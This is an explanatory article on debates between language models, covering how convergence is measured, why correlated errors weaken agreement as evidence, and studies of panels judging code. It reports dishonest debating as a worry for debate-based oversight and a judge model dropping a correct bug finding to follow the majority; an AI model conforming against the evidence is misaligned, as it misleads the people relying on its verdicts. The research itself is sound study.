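# Adversarial debate between language models, and whether their agreement shows that an answer is correct

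## What does it mean for AI debaters to converge?

In a debate between language models, two or more AI systems argue over a question, and then a vote, a shared conclusion or a judge settles the answer. Researchers use debate to get better answers from models and to help a person or a weaker model check a stronger model's work. When the goal is a better answer, the debaters often all give the same answer by the end. How strongly their agreement suggests that the answer is right depends partly on what "converge" means, and researchers use the word for several different things.

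An *agent* is one running instance of a language model in a debate. The agents may be different models or copies of the same model. Copies can disagree because a model usually picks each word partly at random, so two copies can reason differently about the same question.

### Two practices called debate

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, distinguish debate before a judge from "debate" by round-robin discussion and majority vote. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, similarly divide existing systems into judge-based and consensus-driven ones. We call the first kind *judged debate* and the second *group debate*.

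The best-known procedure for group debate comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Each agent first answers the question alone. This is its *blind answer*, or round 0. The software running the debate then adds the other agents' answers and reasoning to each agent's prompt and asks for an updated response. It repeats this step with the new responses. Du and colleagues mostly ran three agents for two rounds.

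In one of their examples, two agents had to find the total number of gems in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent answered 225 by trial and error. The other calculated 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and correctly answered 595. After reading that solution, the first agent corrected its ruby count but not its emerald count, and changed its answer to 560. The two agreed on 595 after one more exchange.

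Du and colleagues wanted the agents to reach a common answer by themselves, and they compared this method with majority voting among separate answers. Later versions combine the two by ending the debate with a vote. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) takes the majority of the last-round answers. Wu and colleagues, whose agents solve logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, do the same and have a supervising model break ties.

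A student who finds the area of a triangle by two methods and gets the same number has more reason to trust it. The case for trusting an answer that debaters agree on rests on this analogy, and Du and colleagues present debate as a similar check for models. The analogy fits the answers agents give before seeing each other's work better than it fits their final ones. By the last round, each agent has read the others' work, much like a student who has seen the second solution before writing it out.

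Judged debate is older than group debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge reads the transcript and decides who won, and one side's win is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice answers Alaska while Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she should lose. Group debate is meant to lead debaters to change their answers, but in judged debate a change counts as defeat, and the output is the judge's verdict whether or not the debaters agree. Experimenters usually compare judged debate with *consultancy*,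 in which one model argues for one answer without an opponent.

Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, built a hybrid form of debate because a model reviewing its own work seldom finds a new line of thought once it has settled on an answer, even a wrong one. An affirmative debater gives its view, and a negative debater is told that it disagrees and asked for its own reasons and answer. They speak in a fixed order, and each sees the exchange so far. After every round a judge, also a language model, decides whether a correct solution has emerged and, if so, ends the debate. If three rounds pass without one, the judge extracts an answer from the transcript.

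Liang and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle about how many times a small circle turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle with three times its radius. The affirmative side divided the circumferences and answered three. The negative side pointed out that going around the large circle adds another turn, and the judge correctly chose four. The setup has opposed sides and a judge, as in judged debate, but its purpose was to reach a better answer, as in group debate, and the judge could be the same model as the debaters. The opening disagreement was also instructed, so it is weak evidence of what either debater would have answered alone.

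Later researchers still copy the procedures in both 2023 papers, but the papers' scores don't show how well current models would do. Du and colleagues, for example, ran their agents on a version of GPT-3.5 that, working alone, got about a third of short arithmetic expressions wrong.

### The test questions

To find out whether agreed answers are right, researchers need questions with known answers, and a few collections recur:

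- MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test across academic and professional subjects, with up to ten options per question where its predecessor MMLU had four.
- GPQA contains graduate-level science questions that experts wrote so that a web search would not easily give the answer; many studies use only its "Diamond" subset.
- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for secondary-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.
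- QuALITY asks multiple-choice questions about long passages of text.

QuALITY is mostly used to test judged debate. In experiments such as those in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the debaters can read the passage and quote from it, while the judge must decide without reading it.

The answer format affects how often debaters agree by luck. If three agents guess independently and uniformly among k options, they all agree with probability 1/k². That is about 6% with four options, 1% with ten, and one in a million on AIME, which has 1,000 possible answers. Real models do not guess uniformly, and copies of one model may make the same mistake, so these figures are lower bounds.

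Tests also become less useful as models improve. When Elasky and colleagues looked for suitable tests in 2026, they found that most of the available ones were either noisily labelled or *saturated*, meaning that strong models score too high for the test to separate them. On a saturated test, nearly every answer is right whether or not the debaters agree on it, so the test can do little to show whether agreement is a sign of correctness.

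### Four senses of convergence

Convergence usually means that the agents end up giving the same answer, and researchers report the share of questions on which this happens. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (Bilgin, Sami and Licato, 2026) compares several rules for stopping a debate, each of which amounts to a different definition of convergence. One rule stops the debate as soon as a majority shares an answer, another requires unanimity, and a third stops it early if a judge ranks the same answer first in two consecutive rounds.

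Their own proposal uses entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents giving answer i. The debate stops when H, the entropy of the agents' answers, falls below a threshold, H_max × (1 − e^(−0.14n)), where n is the number of agents and H_max is the entropy of a perfectly even spread. With three agents and four options, the threshold is about 0.69 bits. A two-to-one split has an entropy of 0.92 bits, so the debate stops only when all three agents agree. With seven agents, the threshold rises to about 1.25 bits, so a four-to-three split, at 0.99 bits, counts as convergence, even though readers may take the word to mean stronger agreement.

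Convergence can also refer to how many rounds the agents take to agree. Du and colleagues could change this number by slightly rewording the prompt, and slower agreement went with better final answers. Agents can agree very quickly. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), seven models from seven providers judged whether pieces of code were correct, and a single round of debate raised unanimity from 39.5% to 95.2% on a fixed set of 291 cases. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had groups of three agents debate for twelve rounds. By the end, roughly 94–99% of the groups that had started out split were unanimous, compared with about 36% when the same agents reconsidered the question without seeing one another's responses.

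Agents can also stop changing their answers without agreeing. For example, two agents may keep answering B while the third keeps answering C. Batra and colleagues record the last round in which any agent changed its answer. This measures stability, so it would count a permanent two-to-one split as settled. Debate can also leave agents further apart. Du and colleagues note that convergence is not guaranteed in general, and *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) reports that on one set of 500 questions, the number with no majority answer rose from 2 to 76 after one round of standard debate.

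In judged debate, "converge" can instead describe training. Irving and colleagues imagined debaters that improve by playing against copies of themselves, as game-playing programs do. They hoped training would settle near a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only its own strategy. They worried that training might cycle instead, with the agents becoming honest, losing the ability to defend against dishonesty, and then starting to lose to dishonest play. Debaters whose training has converged in this sense may still contradict each other in every debate.

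### Measuring agreement

Three quantities are enough for most analysis of agreement on answers: the number of questions (N), the number on which all agents give the same answer at a stated round (A), and the number of those shared answers that are correct (C).

- Agreement rate = A / N
- Consensus accuracy = C / A
- Wrong-consensus rate = (A − C) / N

A *wrong consensus* occurs when all agents agree on an incorrect answer. Du and colleagues give an example in which two agents work out how many toys an hour the fifth worker in a toy factory makes. The correct answer is 18. The agents first answered 22 and 2, then 7 and 18, so one of them was right, but in the next round both answered 3.6.

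Suppose three agents answer 100 questions, and whenever they disagree, they split two against one. Debate persuades some of the dissenters but never changes the majority answer. So there is no *correction* (a wrong initial majority becoming right) and no *collapse* (a right initial majority becoming wrong).

| Course of the debate | Questions | Majority right | Majority wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
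| Agreed from the start | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Split at first, agreed at the end | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Split throughout | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| All questions | 100 | 70 | 30 |

The same 100 questions then give these figures before and after the debate:

| Measure | Blind answers | After debate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agreement rate | 50/100 = 50% | 90/100 = 90% |
| Consensus accuracy | 45/50 = 90% | 63/90 = 70% |
| Wrong-consensus rate | 5/100 = 5% | 27/100 = 27% |
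| Accuracy on disputed questions | 25/50 = 50% | 7/10 = 70% |
| Accuracy on all questions | 70/100 = 70% | 70/100 = 70% |

Before the debate, agreement between the agents is a useful sign that an answer is correct. Agreed answers are right nine times in ten, and disputed ones only half the time. After the debate, the agents agree far more often, but agreed and disputed answers are right equally often. Agreed answers are then right 70% of the time, which is also the group's overall accuracy, so agreement no longer helps a reader judge whether an answer is correct.

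The general rule takes one line of algebra. Write a for the agreement rate, c for consensus accuracy, d for accuracy on disputed questions and p for accuracy overall. Since p = ac + (1 − a)d, it follows that

c − p = (1 − a)(c − d)

The left side is how much more likely an answer is to be right once we learn that the agents agreed on it. It is positive only if c is greater than d, meaning that agreed answers are right more often than disputed ones. If c is smaller than d, agreement is a reason to doubt the answer. Because of the factor (1 − a), when agents agree on 99 questions in 100, learning that they agreed can raise the probability that an answer is right by at most one percentage point, however accurate they are, though a rare disagreement might still be a useful warning.

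Papers differ in which questions they count. Shen and colleagues exclude every question on which the agents agreed from the start. Doing the same with the invented table would give an agreement rate of 40/50, or 80%, instead of 90%, and a consensus accuracy of 18/40, or 45%, instead of 70%. Batra and colleagues include these questions when they report how often groups end up unanimously wrong, so the two sets of figures cannot be compared directly.

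Shen and colleagues also report a case in which agreement became more common but less accurate. They added lines to the agents' prompts describing how each should respond to the others' proposals, ranging from opposing them to following them. On MMLU-Pro questions that began with a split, a group of three open-weight models (models whose developers publish the trained parameters) reached agreement 33.8% of the time at the contrary extreme and 76.9% at the compliant one. The share of agreed answers that were correct fell from 66.9% to 58.4%. Multiplying each agreement rate by its error rate shows that the group agreed on a wrong answer for 11.2% of these questions at the contrary extreme and 32.0% at the compliant one. Even so, the final majority vote was more accurate over all questions at the compliant extreme.

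## How much should agreement count when models answer separately?

Two models that answer a question without seeing each other's work may agree because both found the right answer. They may also agree because both made the same mistake. Agreement between blind answers supports an answer only as far as it is likelier when the answer is right than when it is wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact. Let R mean that the first model's answer is right, W that it is wrong, and A that the second model gives the same answer:

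P(R | A) / P(W | A) = [P(R) / P(W)] × [P(A | R) / P(A | W)]

The left side is the odds that the answer is right after the second model has agreed. The first fraction on the right is the odds before the second model answered. The last fraction, the *likelihood ratio*, is how often the second model agrees with right answers divided by how often it agrees with wrong ones. If it agrees with both equally often, the ratio is 1 and its agreement doesn't change the odds.

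### A worked example

Suppose two models each get 70% of a set of four-option questions right, and their wrong answers fall evenly on the three wrong options. If their errors are independent, the second model agrees with 70% of the first model's right answers but only 10% of its wrong ones, because it errs 30% of the time and picks the same wrong option in a third of those cases. Agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 7, which raises the odds that the answer is right from 7:3 to 49:3, or a 94% chance. Both models are right on 49% of questions and share a wrong answer on 3%, so they agree on 52%.

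If the second model instead copies the first on a random half of the questions and answers the rest independently, the pair agrees on all of the copied half and 52% of the other half, or 76% overall. The share of agreed answers that are right falls to (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.49) / 0.76, or 78%, and the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.5.

| How often the second model copies | Agreement rate | Consensus accuracy | First model's accuracy when they disagree |
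|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never | 52% | 94% | 44% |
| Half the time | 76% | 78% | 44% |
| Always | 100% | 70% | no disagreements |

When the second model copies more, the two models agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct. Someone who saw only the answers might well prefer the pair that agrees 76% of the time. Copying doesn't make disagreement less informative. The first model is right on 44% of disputed questions in both of the first two rows, because the models can disagree only on questions the second model answered independently. Copying here represents anything that can make models answer alike whether or not they are right, such as similar training data or reading one another's answers in a group debate.

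Independent mistakes also coincide less often when a question has more options. If two independent models are each right 70% of the time, the answers they share will be right 84.5% of the time on true-or-false questions, 94% with four options and 98% with ten.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting a majority is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states it for an odd number of voters choosing between two alternatives. Each voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and votes independently, uninfluenced by other voters or any outside factor. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters and approaches 1. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters, 84% with five, and more than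 99.99% with 101.

Those are averages over all possible votes, and a particular vote can be worth much less. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that the majority is right after a vote with a margin of d:

1 / (1 + (q/p)^d)

If fourteen voters each have a 70% chance of being right, their majority is correct 93.8% of the time on average, but only 84.5% of the time when they split eight to six. The strength of the evidence depends only on the margin, so an eight-to-six vote is as strong as two votes that agree. This assumes the voters are independent.

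The condition on accuracy, which is easier to overlook, has to hold for the question at hand. A model that gets 70% of a test right may still tend to give a wrong answer to some of the questions. If voters on a two-option question are each right only 40% of the time, the theorem implies that a larger group is more likely to choose the wrong answer.

### Asking one model many times

*Self-consistency* applies majority voting to a single model. The software sends the model the same question many times, with random sampling so that the reasoning varies, and returns the most common answer. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes the premise that a hard problem has several routes to its one correct answer, while errors lead to different answers. People have since used the share of responses that agree as a measure of confidence in the answer.

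*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports the largest direct test of that use. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants each put GPQA Diamond and AIME questions to models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, drawing 50 samples for each assigned question and 265,000 in all. For each set of 50, Ding recorded how many samples gave the most common answer and whether that answer was right.

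Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, the rank correlation between self-agreement and correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means the two are unrelated and 1 means they rise together perfectly. Agreement was therefore some evidence of correctness in every combination, but the correlation was weakest for the largest model. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of the sets, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement sets.

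On GPQA, GPT-4.1's most common answer was right in 52% of the sets where its samples agreed strongly, only slightly above the 48% for all sets. In the remaining sets, where the samples were more divided, it must have been right about 35% of the time. Low agreement was therefore a useful warning, but high agreement was too common to be reassuring. High agreement was a better sign of correctness for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when it was prompted to reason step by step. Its high-agreement answers were right 72% of the time, compared with 58% for all its answers.

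Some of GPT-4.1's agreement across samples may have come from the option letters rather than the content of the answers. Ding shuffled the answer options on 48 GPQA questions and asked them again. GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content across the orderings on only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's did on 35%. Both models also avoided option D, whichever answer was placed there. Fifty samples with the options in one fixed order would all share this kind of bias.

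The 48% error rate is a poor guide to today's models, because the GPT-4.1 models date from April 2025 and are much weaker than current ones, and the study left out models trained to reason at length before answering. Ding also ran a smaller check on three newer Anthropic models, with ten samples from each model on each of 48 GPQA questions. The largest, Claude Opus 4.7, reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Among the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers with that level of agreement, 20% were wrong. Sonnet's agreement was also more closely related to correctness, with a rank correlation of 0.74 against 0.44 for Opus. The samples are small, and Ding could not control how randomly the Claude models answered. Still, in both families the largest model agreed with itself most and was no more accurate than the mid-sized one.

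Self-agreement is a weak signal of correctness, but it may still be better than the alternatives. On 50 GPQA questions, Ding compared it with the model's stated confidence and with the probability the model gave to its answer being true. Self-agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, though the differences were within the margin of error. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) found a clearer gap on more recent open-weight models when predicting when self-consistency would return a wrong answer. Agreement among samples scored about 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the uncertainty visible within a single answer scored about 0.42.

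In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Ding's data to find out why samples agree on wrong answers. For each question, they used other sets of samples to estimate how strongly a model leaned toward each wrong answer. They then simulated samples that followed this leaning but were otherwise independent, and measured how tightly these clustered on a wrong majority answer. The simulation reproduced 81–93% of the clustering on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. In new runs with five open-weight models, it reproduced practically all of it on both tests.

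Repeated samples can be nearly independent, in that each is a fresh draw, and still mislead, because they all come from the same model's preferences on that question. If the model prefers a wrong answer, more samples only measure that preference more precisely. The AIME remainder may be due to Ding's participants writing their own prompts. A simulation that let preferences vary between sets more than accounted for the remainder. Zhang and colleagues don't claim to know where the preferences come from.

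### Asking several models once

If one model's preferences are the problem, an obvious remedy is to ask models with different preferences. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) tested this with four models from different developers: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model solved every problem alone.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-235B wrote twelve candidate solutions per problem. Self-consistency picked the most common answer, while the jury method picked the candidate whose answer matched the most answers from the other three models. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, self-consistency chose a correct answer for 11 and the jury for 17, which were the only problems where any of the twelve candidates was correct. Using the jury instead of self-consistency raised accuracy from 65.4% to 72.6% on OlympiadBench, a set of 674 olympiad problems, and from 33.3% to 35.9% on GPQA,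 though the GPQA difference could be due to chance.

The jurors might simply have been better at the problems than Qwen. To check, Liu compared panels of different models with repeated samples from each of the same models, which kept average accuracy equal. Mixed panels still gained 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025 and GPQA the difference was only −0.8 to +3.6 points, so the strongest evidence that diversity itself helps comes from the 30 problems in AIME 2024.

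The value of agreement is easier to judge from the four models' direct answers, with the unanimous ones separated out. The overall column gives the accuracy of the panel's most common answer.

| Test | Agreement rate (all four) | Consensus accuracy | Accuracy overall | Wrong-consensus rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2024 | 33.3% | 100% | 70.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 20.0% | 100% | 43.3% | 0% |
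| MATH-500 | 85.0% | 99.5% | 95.6% | 0.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 53.4% | 92.5% | 73.4% | 4.0% |
| GPQA | 13.1% | 76.9% | 36.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.0% | 70.2% | 45.8% | 14.3% |

Unanimity was a strong sign that an answer was right on every test where agreement could be informative. On GPQA, unanimity was rare but doubled the chance that an answer was right. On the two AIME sets, all 16 unanimous answers were correct, as one would expect when an answer can be any of 1,000 numbers and wrong answers are therefore less likely to match. Ding's rank correlations were also generally higher on AIME (0.31 to 0.59) than on GPQA (0.20 to 0.38).

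MMLU-Pro doesn't fit any simple rule about the number of options. Liu attributes its high wrong-consensus rate to multiple choice forcing wrong answers to coincide, but with ten options, this should very rarely happen by chance. Even if all four models erred on every question and guessed evenly among the nine wrong options, they would agree on about 0.14% of questions, a hundredth of the observed rate. Nearly all of the wrong consensus must come from the models favoring the same wrong options, or from faults in the answer key or the grading.

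Stricter or looser marking could change this study's GPQA figures a good deal. Liu examined all six GPQA questions on which the panel was unanimous but marked wrong, and found that two of the answers were correct but worded differently from the key. On a third, all four models gave an enthalpy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole where the key had 11.44 kilojoules per gram, which is the same quantity in another unit. The panel's overall GPQA score of 37% also looks low, given that Ding measured 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone on a subset of the benchmark.

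The other GPQA failures look more like shared misconceptions. In a problem about a particle accelerator, for example, all four models made the same modelling assumption and arrived at 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. Voting cannot expose an error that every model makes, so finding one takes something else, such as showing the models evidence against their unanimous answer.

Liu's results and Ding's conflict less than their titles suggest, because Liu mostly asks which vote picks better answers, while Ding asks how far to trust a given level of agreement. In the matched comparison on AIME 2024, the mixed panel chose more right answers, but the level of agreement among a single model's samples was better than agreement across models at distinguishing right group answers from wrong ones.

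### How often models share mistakes

The advantage of a mixed panel depends on how much its members' mistakes differ. Liu measured this with the *error correlation*, which is 0 when one model's mistakes don't help predict another's and 1 when both always err on the same questions. It averaged 0.68 between repeated samples of one model, 0.52 between models of the same family, and 0.47 between models of different families. In the copying example, the error correlation equals the share of questions that the second model copies. By this measure, models from different developers are close to the middle row of that table and far from the top row, where the models are independent.

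When models err on the same question, it is less harmful if their wrong answers differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using published results for 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On the second, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

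These measurements allow a more realistic version of the earlier example. If two models are each right 70% of the time on four-option questions, their errors have a correlation of 0.47, and they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions both miss, they would agree on 70% of questions and be right on 84% of those. The figures come from different models and tests, so this is only a rough guide. It suggests that a second opinion from another developer's model is worth having, but that agreement raises confidence from 70% to the mid-80s, rather than to the 94% expected if the models' errors were independent.

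More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes they do make overlap more. Kim and colleagues found that models' errors overlapped more when the models had the same developer or the same architecture, and that the errors of accurate models overlapped more even after accounting for these factors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure built to remove the effect of accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions just by both being right, so raw agreement makes good models look alike. Their measure is

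(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of independent models with the same accuracies, calculated as in the worked example. For the pair that copies half the time, this gives (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. The full version also uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the options, so it can register that two models nearly agreed.

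Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty explains little of the trend. Faulty answer keys could explain some of it. When the key is wrong, strong models that answer correctly will seem to share an error, and these cases make up a larger share of the errors as true mistakes become rare. Ding suspected that a minority of the GPQA questions had faulty keys. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show whether the trend has continued in today's strongest models.

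Larger panels run into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The average error correlation was 0.39. Kohli converted this into a number of effective independent votes with a formula from survey statistics, where k is the number of voters and φ their average error correlation:

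k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For nine judges this comes to 2.18 effective votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The same formula applied to Liu's correlations gives about 1.7 effective votes for four models from different families, and at most about 1.5 for any number of samples from one model. That fits Liu's observation that self-consistency stops improving after about eight samples.

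When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same quality. Unanimity was still informative, since the panel as a whole was right on 72% of items. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer and deliberately included many items that divided them, so some of the "errors" are reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

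Choosing models from different families reduces the correlation but may do little about wrong agreement. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 open-weight models judging whether claims were true. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is their error correlation, the share of false claims that both accept is

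p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the overlap that correlation adds. In one set of measurements, where verdicts were read from each model's internal activity instead of its text, pairing models from different families cut the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly.

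That result seems to conflict with the AIME gains in Liu's study because the tasks differ. A true-or-false claim has only one wrong verdict, so models that get the same claim wrong must agree, whereas models that get the same competition problem wrong can give different numbers.

The formula also shows that choosing a more accurate second model can reduce shared errors more than choosing one whose errors are less correlated with the first model's. The two models that are each right 70% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.47, are both wrong on 18.9% of questions. Lowering the correlation by 0.10, as much as changing model families did for Gorbett and colleagues, reduces this to 16.8%. Replacing the second model with one that is right 80% of the time, at the original correlation, reduces it to 14.6%.

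## Does agreement reached during a debate predict a correct answer?

Agreement reached during a debate is usually a weak predictor of a correct answer. Once agents have read one another's work, they tend to agree on nearly every question, including most of those they get wrong, so their agreement on a particular answer hardly changes the odds that it is right. Agreement can still be informative when the agents continue to disagree on many other questions after the debate.

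### Seven judges and one round of debate

The most detailed figures come from *Unanimity Without Persuasion*. Seven models wrote 600 short programs for standard programming exercises. Seven other models judged whether each program was correct, first blind and then in three rounds of debate. In each debate round, a judge saw the other six judges' latest verdicts, unsigned and in random order, with up to 400 characters of reasoning from each, and then judged the program again. The verdicts were checked by running each program on the exercise's full set of tests.

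On 291 of the programs, all seven judges gave a readable verdict in every round. These are the cases mentioned earlier, on which unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2% in a single round. By the third round it had reached 99.3%, while the majority's accuracy had gone from 91.8% to 92.4%. The published rates work out to these counts:

| Measure | Blind verdicts | After three rounds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unanimous verdicts | 115 | 289 |
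| Unanimous but wrong | 8 | 22 |
| Consensus accuracy | 93.0% | 92.4% |
| Split verdicts | 176 | 2 |
| Split with a wrong majority | 16 | 0 |
| Majority's accuracy on all 291 | 91.8% | 92.4% |

Debate changed the majority verdict from wrong to right on two programs and from right to wrong on none. But the judges who had rightly objected to the other wrong verdicts gave in, and by the third round the panel was unanimous on all 22 of its remaining errors.

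On these 291 programs, a split vote by the blind panel was only a weak sign of error. Unanimous blind verdicts were right 93.0% of the time and split ones 90.9%, a gap small enough to be chance. The paper argues that debate destroyed a valuable warning sign, because two-thirds of the blind panel's errors fell on split votes. But 60% of all the votes were split, so a random 60% of the programs would be expected to contain nearly as many errors. The blind judges were unanimous on 40% of the programs their majority got right and 33% of those it got wrong, a likelihood ratio of 1.2, which fell to 1 after the debate.

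Dissent predicted errors much better on the programs missing from this count. The experiment permanently dropped a program as soon as one judge's reply contained no readable verdict, which happened mostly on programs that divided the judges. In the blind votes on all 600 programs, the majority was right on 65.3% of the 98 programs that split the judges four to three, and on 85.5% of the rest. Those 98 programs, a sixth of the total, accounted for about a third of the panel's errors. The experiment dropped 86 of them in the first debate round.

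The study therefore clearly shows that debate removes disagreement, but it provides little evidence about the programs on which disagreement mattered most. Of the 12 close votes that remained in the study, ten moved to a majority of at least six to one within one round. The majority's verdict improved on two of those ten and worsened on none.

One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 losses in that round. The pattern is the same without that judge, with unanimity rising from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round, but this check covers only 298 programs and still leaves out half of the original set. Several of the judges were small, inexpensive models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku, and all of them used the same debate format.

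In a smaller run on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, blind agreement was a stronger sign of a correct answer. On the 141 problems with complete data, the judges were unanimous on 104 before the debate and wrong on one of those. After one round they were unanimous on 137 and wrong on seven, so the accuracy of their unanimous answers fell from 99% to 95%.

Disagreement also lets outside evidence change the result. In a panel of seven, replacing one judge's vote can change the majority only if the vote is four to three. For each of 291 programs, *Unanimity Without Persuasion* replaced each judge's vote in turn with the result of running a fifth of the program's tests. Before the debate, 8 of the 2,037 replacements changed the majority and corrected it each time, though all eight came from just two programs. No replacement changed the majority after any round of debate.

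### How much of the agreement came from arguments

If the judges came round because the others had good arguments, their agreement would deserve more trust than a bare count of votes. To test this, the same study repeated the first debate round under three other conditions, starting each time from the same blind verdicts. On the 280 programs with usable replies in every condition, unanimity came out as follows:

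| What the judges saw before judging again | Unanimous |
|---|---:|
| Nothing yet (blind verdicts) | 43.2% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
| No peer verdicts, only a request to look again carefully | 83.6% |
| Peers' real verdicts without reasons | 89.6% |
| Peers' real verdicts with reasons | 93.9% |

When the models judged the programs a second time without any information about each other's answers, unanimous agreement rose four-fifths as much as it did with full debate. When they saw each other's actual verdicts without the reasons, it rose more than nine-tenths as much. Adding the reasons led the models to agree unanimously on 18 programs that had split them when they saw only the verdicts, but on 6 others they were unanimous only without the reasons. The net gain of 4.3 percentage points from adding reasons is small but probably real.

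The second-look result shows that much of the agreement would have formed without any contact between the judges, so conformity, the usual explanation, cannot explain all of it. A user who sees a unanimous panel after a debate cannot tell whether the judges checked one another's arguments, followed a majority, or dropped a doubt when they reconsidered.

The other judges' verdicts did seem to affect which way a judge moved. In the real debate, 96.3% of changed verdicts went toward the majority shown. When the verdicts shown were random, 89.5% still did, which the paper takes as evidence that judges follow whatever they see. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because each random verdict had an 82% chance of being "correct". Six such verdicts have a "correct" majority about 92% of the time and an "incorrect" one about 1% of the time. A judge that dropped a mistaken objection for its own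 reasons, and so switched to "correct", would nearly always appear to be following the majority.

On seven programs, the judges went from a split vote to a unanimous wrong verdict. In one case, a judge had correctly found a bug but then gave in, citing the vote rather than the code: "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation". The judges also had little room to argue, since they had to state the verdict on the first line of a short reply and saw only the opening of each other's reasoning. Arguments might be more persuasive in longer exchanges.

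### Debates between two agents

With two agents there is no majority to join, but agreement can still settle on the wrong answer. Huang and Caragea (2025), in *MADIAVE*, had pairs of image-reading models work out details that a shop listing implies without stating, such as the shape of a pendant or the room a curtain belongs in. They distinguish three outcomes:

- Correct convergence: both agents keep the right answer, or reach it through debate.
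- Incorrect convergence: both agents keep a wrong answer, or move from a right one to a wrong one.
- No convergence: one or both agents keep changing their answers without settling.

Huang and Caragea describe the third outcome as rare and say that the agents often agree within a round or two. When two copies of GPT-4o debated 1,610 products, the number of changed answers fell from 70 in the first exchange to 20 later on, but by the third round, more of the changes made an answer worse than made it better. Accuracy did not rise as the answers became more stable. In a separate comparison of debate lengths, it was 87.4% after two rounds, counting the first answers as round one, and slightly lower, at 86.8%, after five.

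Weaker models were much less stable. Two copies of Phi-3.5-Vision changed their answers on about 600 of the products in the first exchange, and were still changing them on about 300 after four rounds. Agents can also persuade each other and still disagree. In one debate about a boot, a Llama model correctly answered "ankle boot" and Phi answered "knee high". After reading each other's reasons, each adopted the other's answer.

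In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi and Forkert (2026) had two models debate yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, whose correct answers were computed from an explicit causal model. The debaters were Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, each with 32 billion parameters. One model, chosen at random, answered first. The second read that answer and looked for flaws. If it agreed, the debate ended. Otherwise the first model replied, and if it kept its answer, the second gave a final reply.

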